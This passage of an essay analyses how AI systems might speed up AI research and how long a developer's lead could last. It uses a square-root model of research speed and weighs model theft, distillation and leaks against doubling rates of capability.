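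So far the evidence is mixed. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which is a small gain. The network algorithm and the formal proofs that AI produced in 2026 resemble parts of AI research, especially writing and speeding up code. But it is harder to check whether an experiment was the right one to run next than whether a program got faster, and AI agents did badly when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had them write whole research papers.

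Research also needs computers to run the experiments. As a rough model, suppose that

research speed = √(thinking × computing power)

A developer whose AI gives it 100 times as much thinking, on the same computers, would then work 10 times as fast. A rival with 25 times as much thinking and four times the computing power would match it, because √(25 × 4) is also 10. The square root is an assumption. If experiments were the only bottleneck, extra thinking would add nothing. If better thinking made most experiments unnecessary, extra thinking would add much more than the square root implies. In either case, a lead in ideas is easier to keep when the leader also has at least as many chips as its rivals.

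Copying hurts the leader more directly in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because a trained model is a set of files. A successful thief gets the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only knowledge, and Soviet engineers still had to build the factories. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead gives a fourfold advantage, which a rival could erase immediately by stealing the model. The rival would still need computers to run it. With a quarter of the leader's chips, it could run only about a quarter as many copies, and it would fall behind again if the leader's research stayed faster.

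Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing. They can train their own models on the answers of a competitor's model that is on sale, or see that a new ability is possible and look for a way to reproduce it. A developer could prevent such training by keeping its best model inside the company, but it would lose sales income that helps to buy chips, and its staff could still reveal what they had built.

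Leaks at the speed Mansfield measured would come too late to keep such a race close. If capability doubled every three months, a secret that lasted a year could leave the leader 16 times as capable as its rivals by the time they learned it. At that pace, the gap can stay small only if rivals make the same discoveries independently, within weeks of the leader.
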